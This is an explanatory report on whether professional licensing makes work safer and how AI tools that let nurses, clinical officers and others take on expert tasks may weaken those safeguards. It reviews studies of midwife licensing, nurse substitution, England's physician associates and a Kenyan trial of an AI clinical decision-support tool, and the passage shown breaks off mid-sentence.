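# AI-enabled task shifting and the erosion of credentialing as a safety check

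## What does a professional license protect against?

A professional license is a government's permission to do work that the law bars others from doing. Physicians, lawyers and engineers need one, and a licensing board can suspend it or take it away. Licensing rests partly on the idea that when a mistake could injure someone, a trained person who answers for the result should be there to catch it before it does harm. With artificial intelligence (AI) software that suggests diagnoses, drafts legal documents or runs design calculations, nurses, paralegals, technicians and clients can take on tasks that once went to an expert. Some AI systems complete such tasks with no professional involved. How much this reduces safety, if at all, depends on how much the license was contributing to it.

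### One prescription, three checks

Lisinopril is a common blood-pressure drug that many people take for years. Suppose a 38-year-old woman has taken it for two years and needs a renewal. Her health may have changed since the last one, even if this renewal looks like paperwork. The prescriber who authorizes it, the pharmacist who fills it, and the woman herself could each notice a change.

The prescriber checks her blood pressure to see whether the drug still works, and her kidney function because lisinopril can damage the kidneys. The US label, reproduced on the website MedPath, includes instructions to monitor kidney function periodically. Pregnancy is a more serious concern because drugs of this type can injure or kill the developing fetus. The label text at DrugCentral, an online drug database, includes a boxed warning to stop lisinopril as soon as possible once pregnancy is detected.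 If a psychiatrist has started her on lithium, lisinopril can raise the lithium to toxic levels, and DrugCentral's interaction notes include instructions for blood tests while a patient takes both.

The pharmacist comes next. Federal rules for Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, require a review before a pharmacy fills a prescription. The eCFR's *Prospective drug review*, part of the online code of federal regulations, lists seven problems to look for: two drugs of the same class taken together, a drug that clashes with the patient's disease, a harmful combination of drugs, a wrong dose, a wrong duration, an allergy, and misuse. The pharmacist must also make a reasonable effort to record the patient's illnesses, allergies and medicines, and must offer advice, which the patient may refuse. States have similar rules. The New Hampshire Code of Administrative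 Rules' *Prospective Drug Review* requires a pharmacist who spots one of these problems to take steps to resolve it, and the Iowa Administrative Code's *Prospective drug use review* (2008) adds a call to the prescriber where necessary.

The woman has no license, but she knows things the other two do not. According to a patient leaflet from the University of New Mexico, people on lisinopril should tell their doctor and pharmacist about everything they take, including aspirin and similar painkillers, potassium supplements and herbal products. She may be the only one who knows that she buys ibuprofen at the supermarket, or that she could be pregnant, but she may not know that either fact matters.

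These checks overlap only in part. The pharmacist can catch the lithium if it is on the pharmacy's record, but seldom sees kidney results. If the prescriber forgets to order the kidney test, probably nobody later in the chain will notice. Some errors can be caught by only one person, so the effect of removing someone from the chain depends on which errors the others could catch.

### The vocabulary

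A credential is any formal proof of training or competence, such as a degree, certificate or license. Allard (2016), in *Adding questions on certifications and licenses to the Current Population Survey*, describes how US government statisticians separated the types. A school awards an educational certificate to someone who completes a course. A private body awards a certification, usually after an examination. A government agency awards a license, the only one of the three that gives its holder legal authority to work in an occupation.

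People use the terms "license" and "certification" more loosely in ordinary speech. Some people interviewed by government researchers thought the two were the same thing, and states use at least four names for a schoolteacher's permit, which is a license whatever it is called. Licenses are also far more common than certifications. In 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 21.5 percent of US wage and salary workers held a license, and 2.4 percent held a certification but no license. Among government employees, 36.8 percent held a license.

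Most licenses cover only part of a field. A license's scope of practice defines which tasks its holder may do, and under whose supervision. Supervision means that a more highly licensed person directs the work and is responsible for it, whether in the same room or by reading the file later. In the United States, the states set these limits for health workers, and the limits may not match what a worker can do. The Center for Health Workforce Studies' *Expanding Roles of Health Workers to Meet Patient Needs* distinguishes professional competence (what someone is trained to do) from legal scope (what the state lets them do).

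Task shifting means moving a task from more highly trained workers to workers with shorter training. In *Exploring vertical task shifting*, Meland, Rydningen and colleagues (2026) call this vertical, to distinguish it from task exchanges between professions with comparable education. Unauthorized practice means doing work without the license the law requires for it.

| Term | Medicine | Law | Engineering |
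|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | A medical degree | A law degree | An engineering degree |
| Certificate | A nurse's certificate from a wound-care course | A college's paralegal certificate | A certificate in computer-aided drafting |
| License | A state medical license | Admission to a state bar | A professional engineer's license |
| Scope of practice | Nurse practitioners may prescribe, though some states require a physician's oversight | In Washington State, licensed legal technicians may advise on some family-law matters | An engineer may not practice architecture |
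| Supervision | A dentist oversees a hygienist | A lawyer corrects and answers for a paralegal's draft | A licensed engineer directs an unlicensed designer |
| Task shifting | A nurse takes over diabetes follow-up from a doctor | A paralegal drafts a document that a junior lawyer once wrote | A technician runs a calculation that an engineer once did by hand |
| Unauthorized practice | Someone without a license prescribes drugs | A non-lawyer sells legal advice | Someone without a license offers to design a bridge |

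Licensing laws reserve only part of the work in a field for license holders. O'Beirne (2024), in *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals*, notes that pure computer drafting, collecting samples and laboratory testing commonly fall outside the legal definition of engineering, so technicians may do them without a licensed engineer in control. The gap in law is different because Americans may generally represent themselves in court. A tenant who writes their own court filing with a chatbot's help is therefore not practicing law without a license, even if the filing is bad.

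### Five protections in one document

Regulators tend to describe licensing by the powers they use. The World Health Organization's guidance *Health practitioner regulation* lists setting standards for education and minimum competence and conduct, handling complaints and discipline, and informing the public. *World Health Organization Guidance on Health Practitioner Regulation* (Badr, Bealchew, Benton et al., 2024) includes control over who enters the profession. For the person a mistake would harm, licensing provides five protections, which are worth separating because each can disappear without the others.

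Licensing boards first screen applicants, rejecting those who fail the examination or, for American lawyers, the character review. A patient in an emergency room cannot vet the doctor, so someone must do it beforehand. Most screening happens once, at the start of a career, though license holders must renew periodically.

Training is a separate protection, since a gifted reader might pass a written test without having met a patient. Much of what a physician learns goes unused on an ordinary day. Most lisinopril renewals are uneventful, and someone following a checklist could handle them. The long training matters when a patient mentions in passing that her lips have been swelling, because the drug can cause swelling of the face and throat that may block the airway.

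A license also marks the point beyond which its holder must refer the case to someone else. That point is clearer in law than in practice. One nurse interviewed by Meland and colleagues, new to a team of doctors, remembered wondering "what did I have permission to do independently?" The Center for Health Workforce Studies also warns that overly restrictive scopes of practice limit access to care and raise its cost. A patient who cannot get an appointment with the proper license holder is not protected by that person's skill.

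A license also gives a board someone to punish. O'Beirne explains that an engineer who seals a design is personally liable for it, and that an employer can pay for the engineer's legal defense but cannot shield the engineer from the licensing board. The engineer therefore has a reason to refuse an employer who wants to cut corners. A board can also stop a dangerous practitioner from working anywhere in its state, whereas an employer can only dismiss the person. Accountability can move with a task. A Norwegian doctor told Meland and colleagues that the hardest step in handing work to nurses was persuading fellow doctors that "nurses do make mistakes, but they are also accountable for those mistakes."

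The fifth protection, a second reader, is missing from the regulators' lists, perhaps because no single license produces it. It arises when the law divides a task between two license holders, such as a prescriber and a pharmacist. The pharmacist has a separate duty and a license to lose, and can therefore question a physician's order. Similarly, an opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to check a lawyer's citations, and a city's plan reviewer may check a structural engineer's drawings. How much a second reader helps depends on whether he or she knows enough to disagree.

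None of the five protections strictly requires a license. A clinic can train its staff for one task, a hospital can insist on two signatures, and a court can award damages against someone with no credential. A license bundles the protections, so a patient who knows only that the doctor is licensed can count on all of them.

### Task shifting before AI

Health ministries had to take this bundle apart and reassemble it long before AI. In June 2006 the member states of the United Nations agreed to work toward universal access to HIV prevention, treatment and care by 2010, but there were too few health workers to deliver it. WHO's brochure *Task shifting to tackle health worker shortages* counted 57 countries with crippling shortages, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. It estimated the gap at more than 4 million health workers, including at least 2.4 million doctors, nurses and midwives. Training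 enough physicians to fill the gap would have taken decades.

Ministers met in Addis Ababa in January 2008 for the first international conference on task shifting. WHO's announcement, *Global health leaders convene to tackle HIV/AIDS and health worker crises* (2008), described task shifting as moving tasks to less specialized workers to free the time of doctors and nurses. WHO published its guidelines, *Task Shifting: Rational Redistribution of Tasks among Health Workforce Teams*, the same year. Their 22 recommendations allow clinicians who are not physicians to do most of the clinical work of HIV care, and allow nurses and community health workers to each take on a wide range of tasks.

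WHO attached conditions to task shifting. Countries were to define each role and the competence it requires, and to provide standardized, accredited training tied to certification. Workers were to have regular supervision and clinical mentoring from people competent to give it, and a working referral system that they knew how to use. WHO also wanted governments to keep training more professionals in the meantime.

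This was a careful trade among the five protections. Training and screening became shorter and narrower, while the other three were meant to become stronger through a clearer limit on practice, a way to refer hard cases, and a supervisor to review the work.

Supervision, however, takes up the time of scarce experts. Norway had this problem even under much easier conditions. Between 2018 and 2024 it tested teams of doctors, nurses and secretaries in 17 general practices, where nurses took on chronic illness and home visits. The nurses and doctors met regularly to review cases as a form of quality control. A doctor outside the project, who had hired a nurse for diabetes follow-up, told Meland and colleagues that such an arrangement requires a doctor with enough time for training and collaboration. Governments in a hurry may skip some of this training and supervision. During the COVID-19 pandemic,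 according to Badr and colleagues, governments widened scopes of practice, put trainees to work and simplified entry to practice.

AI is attractive at this point because it offers the less-trained worker an adviser who is always available and costs the doctor no time.

### Three ways of bringing in the AI

In one arrangement, a less-credentialed worker does the task with AI's help. For example, a nurse might take over lisinopril renewals using software that reads the chart and recommends renewing, changing or stopping the drug. The task loses the protection of the physician's training and screening but keeps the nurse's, and a named person is still accountable because a board can discipline the nurse. The law still limits what the nurse may do, but the limit becomes harder to notice. Under the WHO scheme, workers referred patients when their own knowledge ran out, whereas a nurse whose software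 has a recommendation for every chart may never reach that point. If the software also replaces the supervising doctor, nobody with more training reviews the nurse's decisions, and the nurse is the only person reviewing the software's recommendations.

When clients or patients use AI themselves, they lose almost all the protections of a professional license. A tenant who uses a chatbot to prepare a court case has had no screening or training, has no set limit at which to stop, and has no license that a board could withdraw. Only the judge and the other side's lawyer are left to check the tenant's work, and that lawyer is not there to help the tenant.

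Alternatively, the AI drafts and a professional reviews. On paper, this removes little of the protection, since the reviewer has been screened and trained, works within a scope and can lose a license. But it can remove one of two trained readings. If software replaces the junior lawyer who drafts documents for a partner to correct, only one person with a law degree thinks about each document instead of two. The reviewer's job also changes from forming a judgment to approving one. Engineers have objected to that kind of review for reasons that predate AI. The National Society of Professional Engineers, whose position O'Beirne quotes, holds that reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design does not meet a licensed engineer's obligations.

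An AI can also act alone, as in Utah's pilot for prescription renewals. Unless lawmakers create substitutes, this removes the screening, the training and the individual who can be punished. A state can fine the company or end its permission, but no clinician's license is at stake in a particular renewal. The limit remains only as a rule in the software about which patients to hand over to a human. A second person checks the prescription only where the law still requires it. For the woman on lisinopril, that person is the pharmacist, who may well catch the lithium. Catching the overdue kidney test is left to the software alone, and the pregnancy may come to light only if the software asks about it and she knows she is pregnant.

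## Did credentials make work safer before AI?

Economists have argued since at least the 1960s about whether licenses make work safer or mainly protect license holders' incomes. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, mostly in medicine.

### The economic argument

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), Kenneth Arrow gave the best-known account of why licenses exist. Patients cannot try out a treatment before they buy it, and often cannot judge it afterwards either, since people recover from many illnesses on their own. Arrow saw entry requirements for doctors as society's way of reducing that uncertainty. He also noted that if only physicians may do anything that counts as medicine, they spend expensive hours on jobs that need only a small part of their training.

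Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) models a market in which customers know how good practitioners are on average but cannot tell one from another. In an invented town, three midwives provide care worth $40, $100 and $160 to a family, and could earn $30, $80 and $120 in other work over the same time. Families offer the average value, $100. The best midwife could earn $120 elsewhere, so she quits. The average falls to $70, so the middle one quits too, and only the weakest remains. The town gains $10 from her, because her care is worth $40 and she gave up $30 to provide it.

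If the town bars only the weakest midwife, families will pay $130 for either of the other two, both stay, and the town gains $60. But if the best midwife writes the rules, she has a reason to bar the middle one too. She can then charge $160 instead of $130, but the town's gain drops to $40. Leland concluded more generally that a profession that sets its own entry standard tends to set it too high.

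Carl Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treated the license as a compulsory investment in training. Good training lowers the cost of doing good work, so people who have it do more good work. But the price of the service has to cover the training. Customers who care a lot about quality benefit, while those who would have settled for something cheaper are worse off.

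Milton Friedman was much more hostile to licensing. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he observed that the people who lobby for it are usually members of the trade rather than its customers. He thought certification was enough, since the state could vouch for trained practitioners and still let the public hire anyone. He argued that licensing physicians raises prices and reduces the number of doctors, so some patients go to less skilled practitioners or get no care. The average patient may therefore get worse care even if the average doctor improves.

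Friedman's point means that a good test of whether credentials made work safer counts everyone who needed the service, including people whom licensing priced out of the market. Comparing licensed with unlicensed practitioners is not enough, because it leaves those people out.

### What happened when states licensed midwives

In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) tested whether licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths in the United States. In the early twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home with one attendant, a doctor or a midwife, and in most states anyone could work as a midwife. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began requiring midwives to have a license, at different times. The researchers compared the change in maternal deaths after each state's law with the change in states that had not changed theirs, allowing for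 fixed differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year. They counted deaths among all mothers, whether a doctor or a midwife attended them.

Licensing midwives cut maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. Maternal mortality averaged about 648 deaths per 100,000 live births over the period, so the laws prevented roughly 45 deaths per 100,000 births. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War. If licensing did not change that share, deaths among their own patients fell by about 18 percent.

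Cleaner water and better public knowledge of germs do not appear to explain the drop in maternal deaths after states began licensing midwives. The estimated effect hardly changed when Anderson and colleagues controlled for typhoid deaths and for a form of tuberculosis that spreads in milk. Deaths from tetanus, and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, did not fall when states introduced the laws, though better general hygiene should have reduced them. Maternal deaths had also not started falling faster in those states before the laws passed.

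The requirements were often modest. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness, intelligence and a reputation for calling a doctor to difficult births, with no examination. In states that asked only for basic instruction from a nurse or health officer, deaths still fell by about 5 percent. The fall looked larger where midwives had to graduate from a school, but the difference could be due to chance. Much of the training taught midwives what to avoid. Dodd wrote in 1920 that South Carolina's training was "principally of what not to do", plus simple rules of cleanliness. Several states banned midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and New Jersey and Washington required them to call a physician when labor looked abnormal. Deaths from childbed fever, an infection that clean hands help to prevent, fell by about 8 percent. Deaths in childbirth from other causes fell by about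 7 percent, which is consistent with midwives recognizing trouble and calling for help in time.

The politics behind these laws were as self-interested as Friedman would have expected. Doctors, who competed with midwives, blamed them for childbed fever, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies from the time showed higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives, partly because doctors carried infections from their other patients and overused forceps. The laws that resulted from the doctors' campaign still saved lives, so a lobby's motive is weak evidence about a rule's effect.

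It would be a mistake to carry the midwife result over to every license. These states went from no rules to some rules, while most arguments today are about making existing rules tighter or looser, and there the gains are harder to find. Anderson and colleagues summarize several such studies:

- Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of US Air Force recruits who grew up in states with strict and loose licensing of dentists. The recruits' dental health was no different, though the stricter rules seemed to raise the price of basic services.
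- Markowitz and colleagues (2017) found no effect on birth weight, length of pregnancy or birth injuries from requiring certified nurse midwives to work under a physician. The requirement did make cesarean sections more likely.
- Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that barring nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training, from prescribing controlled drugs made no difference to infant deaths. It went with higher prices for children's checkups.
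- Hotz and Xiao (2011) found that state rules for child care reduced the number of centers and raised the quality of the service.

Hall and Horwitz argue in *Midwifery Licensing* that today's laws against independent practice by midwives raise costs, cut access and may make women and babies less safe. They wrote for the Mercatus Center, a research group that generally favors lighter regulation. Their claim is consistent with the historical result, because initial training requirements and limits on practice can save lives even if later ones mostly add cost.

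### Nurses in doctors' jobs

Moving work from doctors to nurses also adjusts existing rules. Doctors have much more training than nurses. In *8 things we learned about scope creep this year*, written for the American Medical Association (AMA), O'Reilly puts clinical training at 12,000 to 16,000 hours for physicians and 500 to 750 for nurse practitioners.

The Cochrane review *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018) covered 18 trials that randomly assigned patients to a nurse or a doctor. All but one took place in rich countries. Some nurses saw everyone who came in or everyone with an urgent complaint, and others followed patients with one chronic illness, such as diabetes.

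Eight of the trials, with 36,529 patients, reported deaths. About 4.8 per 1,000 patients died under nurses' care and 6.3 under doctors' care, a ratio of 0.77. The margin of error runs from 0.57 to 1.03, so nurses may have reduced deaths or made no difference, and Laurant and colleagues rate the certainty as low. They are more confident about other results. Blood pressure was probably slightly better under nurses, most other health measures were similar, and patients were probably a little more satisfied. Nurses also spent longer on each consultation, which might explain some of the benefit.

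In many of these trials, though, the nurse could ask a doctor for advice. The trials therefore show that a nurse who can consult a doctor can replace a doctor in ordinary primary care, but they are weaker evidence about nurses working alone. Laurant and colleagues also could not tell what level of nursing education worked best.

Emergency departments are a harder test. Chan and Chen (2022, revised 2025), in *The Productivity of Professions*, studied 1.1 million emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals after December 2016, when the hospitals began letting nurse practitioners work without physician supervision. Hospitals give nurse practitioners the healthier patients, so comparing their patients directly with physicians' patients would mislead. Chan and Chen compared patients who came to the same department at the same time of day, week and year, but when different numbers of nurse practitioners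 were on duty. When more are on duty, an arriving patient is more likely to see one, however ill the patient is.

On average the nurse practitioners did worse. Their patients stayed 11 percent longer, cost 7 percent more to treat in the department, and had 20 percent more preventable hospitalizations within 30 days, meaning admissions that good earlier care should avoid. Chan and Chen found no significant difference in deaths, but their estimate runs from 0.34 percentage points fewer to 0.11 more, so a small harm is possible. The nurse practitioners ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often, as less confident clinicians might. The simple comparison had made them look cheaper and safer, which is a good reason to distrust studies of staff substitution that ignore which patients each group sees.

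The gap between nurse practitioners and physicians was smaller for patients with fewer other illnesses and less severe conditions, and on some measures it narrowed as practitioners gained experience. Nurse practitioners earned about half as much as physicians, but sending them a quarter of all emergency patients would still cost the veterans' system a net $129 million a year. If they took the simplest quarter of cases instead, the extra cost would be about a fifth of what it is for cases of average complexity.

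Chan and Chen also found that performance varied more within each profession than between the two. In 38 percent of random pairings, the nurse practitioner outperformed the physician, so a license reflected a real difference in averages but was a weak guide to how well an individual performed. Yet the hospitals set pay and assigned hard cases largely by profession and hardly at all by individual performance.

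These results conflict less with the nurse trials than they first seem to. Primary care has more simple cases, and its nurses often had a doctor to ask. Chan and Chen cite Currie and Zhang (2025), who found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than physicians in veterans' primary care, in years when most of them worked under a physician's oversight. The older trials also have weaknesses, since some compared fewer than ten nurses with fewer than ten doctors and many followed patients for a year or less. *A global perspective of advanced practice nursing research* pools 117 systematic reviews and reports that advanced practice nurses matched or beat the comparison group, often physicians, on many indicators, but reviews of small or badly matched studies inherit those studies' flaws.

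Doctors and nurse practitioners both have a stake in how people read this research. The AMA put one of Chan and Chen's results unfavorable to nurse practitioners in a headline, *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. According to O'Reilly, an AMA-backed partnership has spent more than $3.5 million since 2007 on campaigns over scope of practice, and medical associations have helped defeat more than 100 state proposals to widen the scope of other professions. Nurse practitioners gain pay and status when such proposals pass. Three nurse practitioners with doctorates sued California for the right to call themselves "doctor".

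### England's physician associates

The same dispute became a national controversy in England. Physician associates see patients under a doctor's supervision and have much shorter training than doctors. The National Health Service (NHS) had fewer than 20 in general practice in 2015 and the equivalent of more than 2,000 full-time associates there in June 2024. A 2023 plan called for a fivefold increase in their overall number. Some hospitals used associates to fill gaps in doctors' rotas without allowing for their shorter training, and several patients died after seeing one. In November 2024 the health secretary commissioned Professor Gillian Leng to find out whether the role was safe.

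*The Leng review* (Leng, 2025) could not settle whether credentials made work safer. Leng's team screened 608 records and kept 24 as core research, none of it randomized. Few of the studies adjusted for differences in patients or supervision. The evidence on safety in general practice was limited to two pre-pandemic studies that disagreed, one newer study that had not been peer reviewed, and an analysis of coroners' reports. In hospitals, coroners' reports mentioned associates more often than expected for their numbers, but associates were no more likely than other staff to be involved in "never events", the serious errors that hospitals should always be able to prevent. A study in emergency departments found that associates' patients returned within a week about as often as those of second-year doctors, but it could detect only a difference of 50 percent or more.

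Even a favorable result would have been hard to interpret, because every associate in these studies had a supervisor. Doctors told Leng that they regularly caught potential safety incidents before these reached the patient. If so, the records show how safe the associate and the doctor were together. Leng herself noted that similar results for associates and junior doctors are not evidence that one can safely replace the other.

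She found no convincing reason to abolish the role but concluded that it should change. Most of her 18 recommendations add limits or clearer lines of responsibility. She recommended that associates be called "physician assistants" again and wear clothing and badges that distinguish them from doctors, because bereaved relatives said they would have sought more help if they had known that no doctor was involved. New assistants should work in hospitals for two years before moving to general practice. Each should have a named supervising doctor, and doctors should get training and time for that supervision. Safety systems should record which type of staff was involved in an incident, which would make the next review easier.

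The most disputed recommendation concerns "undifferentiated" patients, whom no clinician has yet assessed. Leng said assistants should see them only under clearly defined national protocols, because the risk of missing something unusual is highest when symptoms are new. Doctors had pushed for this restriction. Among those who had recently worked with associates, only 29 percent in general practice and 14 percent in hospitals thought it appropriate for associates to diagnose illness.

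The government accepted every recommendation on the day she published them. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) was pleased to see many of its own proposals in the report. But *PAs and AAs 'should be renamed assistants'* (Ireland, 2025) reports that the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, called the review an "inadequate response" to a patient safety scandal. The union also has an interest in doctors' training opportunities, which its standing campaign, *Preventing doctor substitution*, covers alongside safety.

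Supporters of the associates went to court, arguing that Leng found no evidence that associates were unsafe and that the government acted without publishing an assessment of the effects. According to Fitness to Practise News' *High Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review* (2026), the court first refused permission for the case based on written submissions, finding that Leng had exercised independent judgment. Another decision was pending after an oral hearing in September 2026. The associates are right about the evidence, but the lack of proof of harm means little because the studies were too small to detect it.

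Leng reopened the argument in October 2026 by publishing a draft protocol. The Doctors' Association UK (DAUK, 2026) says the protocol would let assistants assess undifferentiated patients in hospitals and emergency departments, and limited groups of them in general practice. One mid-career trainee doctor could supervise up to three assistants day to day. DAUK's co-chair, Matt Kneale, warned that "the exception in the Leng Review swallows the rule". Under the draft, a senior doctor still leads the team and a supervisor settles the final diagnosis. *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA* (Pye, 2026) reported on December 4, while the consultation was still open, that the government would not name the 84 organizations it had approached.

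### A specialist treatment without the specialist

A project in Nigeria set limits on a treatment before handing it over to less specialized staff. Severe jaundice in newborns can damage the brain, and the standard treatment is blue light, which breaks down the pigment bilirubin in the skin. Many Nigerian hospitals lack reliable power and pediatricians. Amadi, Antia-Obong and colleagues (2026), in *Solar-powered phototherapy for severe neonatal hyperbilirubinemia in low-resource settings*, tested a solar-powered device first under specialists at a teaching hospital, then at other large hospitals, and then at 11 mission hospitals where junior doctors, nurses and health assistants did most of the work.

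By the last stage, the staff had few decisions left to make. A meter held against the baby's skin measured bilirubin, and treatment normally began above 9.5 milligrams per deciliter, with lower thresholds for some very young or premature babies. Written procedures set three-hour sessions of light with 15-minute breaks for feeding. Specialists advised remotely. Babies who needed an immediate blood exchange, or who had another emergency such as sepsis, went elsewhere for treatment first. Running the project in stages also helped, because a faulty batch of cots broke at the large hospitals and the team redesigned the cots before the mission hospitals began.

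All 663 treated babies, 245 of them at the mission hospitals, reached the target level and went home, with no reported deaths. But the study had no comparison group, and the team had complete data on only 155 babies. Some mission hospitals also treated milder cases. At one, the average peak reading was 9.0, compared with 16.2 at the teaching hospital. Amadi and colleagues say little about how the staff were trained. The project shows that junior staff can run a treatment like this, but not whether they did so as safely as specialists would have.

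### Which tasks moved safely

The tasks that shifted without measurable harm had limits set in advance. Midwives attended normal births and called a doctor for the others. Nurses followed up patients with diabetes or high blood pressure, or saw patients with ordinary complaints and could consult a doctor. In the emergency departments Chan and Chen studied, cases varied widely, and the performance gap grew with patient complexity. This pattern is the best evidence that narrowing a task makes it safer to hand over.

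The midwife laws offer some support for a referral route, since there were fewer deaths from complications that midwives could recognize but not treat. The evidence for written protocols is weaker. The Nigerian project relied heavily on them, but it had no comparison group.

The evidence for supervision is mixed. English doctors say they catch errors, but nobody has counted the errors and the doctors have an interest in the answer. Markowitz and colleagues found that requiring physicians to supervise nurse midwives made no difference to the babies they studied. Chan and Chen found that nurse practitioners did no better when more capable physicians were on duty. A supervisor who is only present in the building or named on a form may add little. Regular case review is a different form of supervision. One Norwegian doctor told Meland and colleagues that a nurse's duties had grown from laboratory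 work to full clinical assessments as the doctor came to trust the nurse's judgment, but no study here isolates the effect of such review on patients. None of the studies varied narrow tasks, protocols, referral routes and supervision one at a time, so nobody can say how much safety would remain if a health service kept the first three and dropped supervision.

All four also depend on someone recognizing what kind of case it is. In Nigeria that recognition came mostly from a meter reading, and midwives learned a short list of danger signs. There is no such reading for a patient who walks into an emergency department with a new headache. Most headaches are harmless, and a dangerous one may look the same when the patient arrives.

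## Can a less-trained worker with AI match the expert?

Software that reads a patient's notes and suggests what might be wrong could help less-trained workers with this problem of recognition. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), the economist David Autor argues that AI could let many more people take on expert tasks. Computers made information easy to get, but turning it into decisions still took years of training, so the gains went to doctors, lawyers and other experts, while computers replaced many of their clerks. Unlike older software, AI learns from examples, so it can help with judgments that nobody knows how to write down as rules. If nurses and paralegals could make more of those judgments, health care and legal help would cost less and people without elite degrees would have better jobs.

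Autor uses the nurse practitioner as his model for how less-trained workers can take on expert tasks. Nurses and doctors created the job in the 1960s because primary care physicians were scarce. Establishing it required new training programs, a certificate and a long fight over scope of practice. Electronic records later helped nurse practitioners make better decisions. Autor also cites experiments in office work. In one, the weakest writers who had ChatGPT wrote about as well as the median writer without it. In another, new customer service agents with an AI assistant learned in three months what otherwise took ten. These results are encouraging, but a bad marketing email usually does less harm than a medical error.

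Autor calls his argument a claim about what is possible. He predicts that AI will raise the abilities of people who already have some training, but that it will generally not make high-stakes work safe for people who have none. As an example, he imagines replacing the fuse box in his old house with only a how-to video as a guide. His fuse box differs slightly from the one in the video, and he risks a shock or a fire, whereas an electrician could have used the same video safely. Similarly, he thinks an experienced medical worker could learn to use a new type of catheter with AI guidance, but an untrained person would be in trouble as soon as something unexpected happened.

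The case for giving AI to less-trained workers is strongest where no expert is available. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the primary care. They have a three-year diploma and see patients alone, often with nobody senior to ask. A tool that makes a clinical officer somewhat better is worth having even if the officer still falls short of a physician.

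Whether a less-trained worker with AI matches an expert depends on what is measured. The worker might be right as often as the expert on average and still miss the rare dangerous case. If one patient in a thousand has a dangerous condition, a worker who misses it every time can still be right about the other 999. Better decisions may also fail to make patients healthier. Most studies measure only average accuracy, which does not establish that the worker catches rare dangerous cases or that patients end up healthier.

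### The Kenyan trial

The best test so far of AI help for less-trained clinicians took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. It runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's electronic record, and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one. The clinician may accept the advice, change it or ignore it.

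The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the record system with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). They randomized officers instead of patients because officers would carry what they learned from the AI into later appointments. From April to July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, excluding people who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral.

Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. A treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two physicians from a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event. Neither the research assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had the AI.

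Agweyu and colleagues compared 9,347 patients, leaving out some they had lost touch with and others who had seen more than one officer. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose officers did not. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77). The margin of error runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher (0.55 to 1.08), so the AI may have reduced or increased failures.

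Two press accounts of the trial accordingly report different results, both accurately. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw figures, which are slightly worse with AI. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives a 23 percent decrease in failures that was not statistically significant.

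### Why the raw and adjusted figures point different ways

The most likely explanation is that the two groups of officers were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group and 9 percent of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2 percent and 13 percent. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw totals combine the effect of the AI with the effect of the clinic.

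Suppose there are only two clinics. At the first, treatment fails for 4 percent of patients without AI and 3 percent with it. At the second, it fails for 1 percent without AI and 0.75 percent with it. The AI cuts failures by a quarter at both. Now suppose that each group has 1,000 patients, spread unevenly:

| | First clinic | Second clinic | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 600 patients, 18 failures | 400 patients, 3 failures | 21 (2.1 percent) |
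| Without AI | 300 patients, 12 failures | 700 patients, 7 failures | 19 (1.9 percent) |

The AI group looks worse in total only because more of its patients went to the clinic where treatment fails more often.

The adjusted figure avoids this by allowing for differences between clinics and between individual officers, so it is the better estimate. It is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues also found that the estimates favored the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

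The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers designed it to detect a drop in failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, a reduction few primary care tools achieve. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. Hospitalizations and deaths were even rarer, with 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but warn that the trial could not detect rare serious harms.

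The trial also had clinical officers in both groups, and physicians only judged the results. The trial can therefore show whether AI improves an officer's work, but not whether AI closes the gap with a physician.

### What improved, and what officers did with the advice

The clearest improvement was in the notes. The panel rated the records of 2,000 visits, and officers with AI Consult had about 70 percent higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Some of this improvement may reflect better writing more than better care, since officers could copy the system's suggestions into the record. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the care of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Officers with the AI spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, and running the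 model cost 4 cents.

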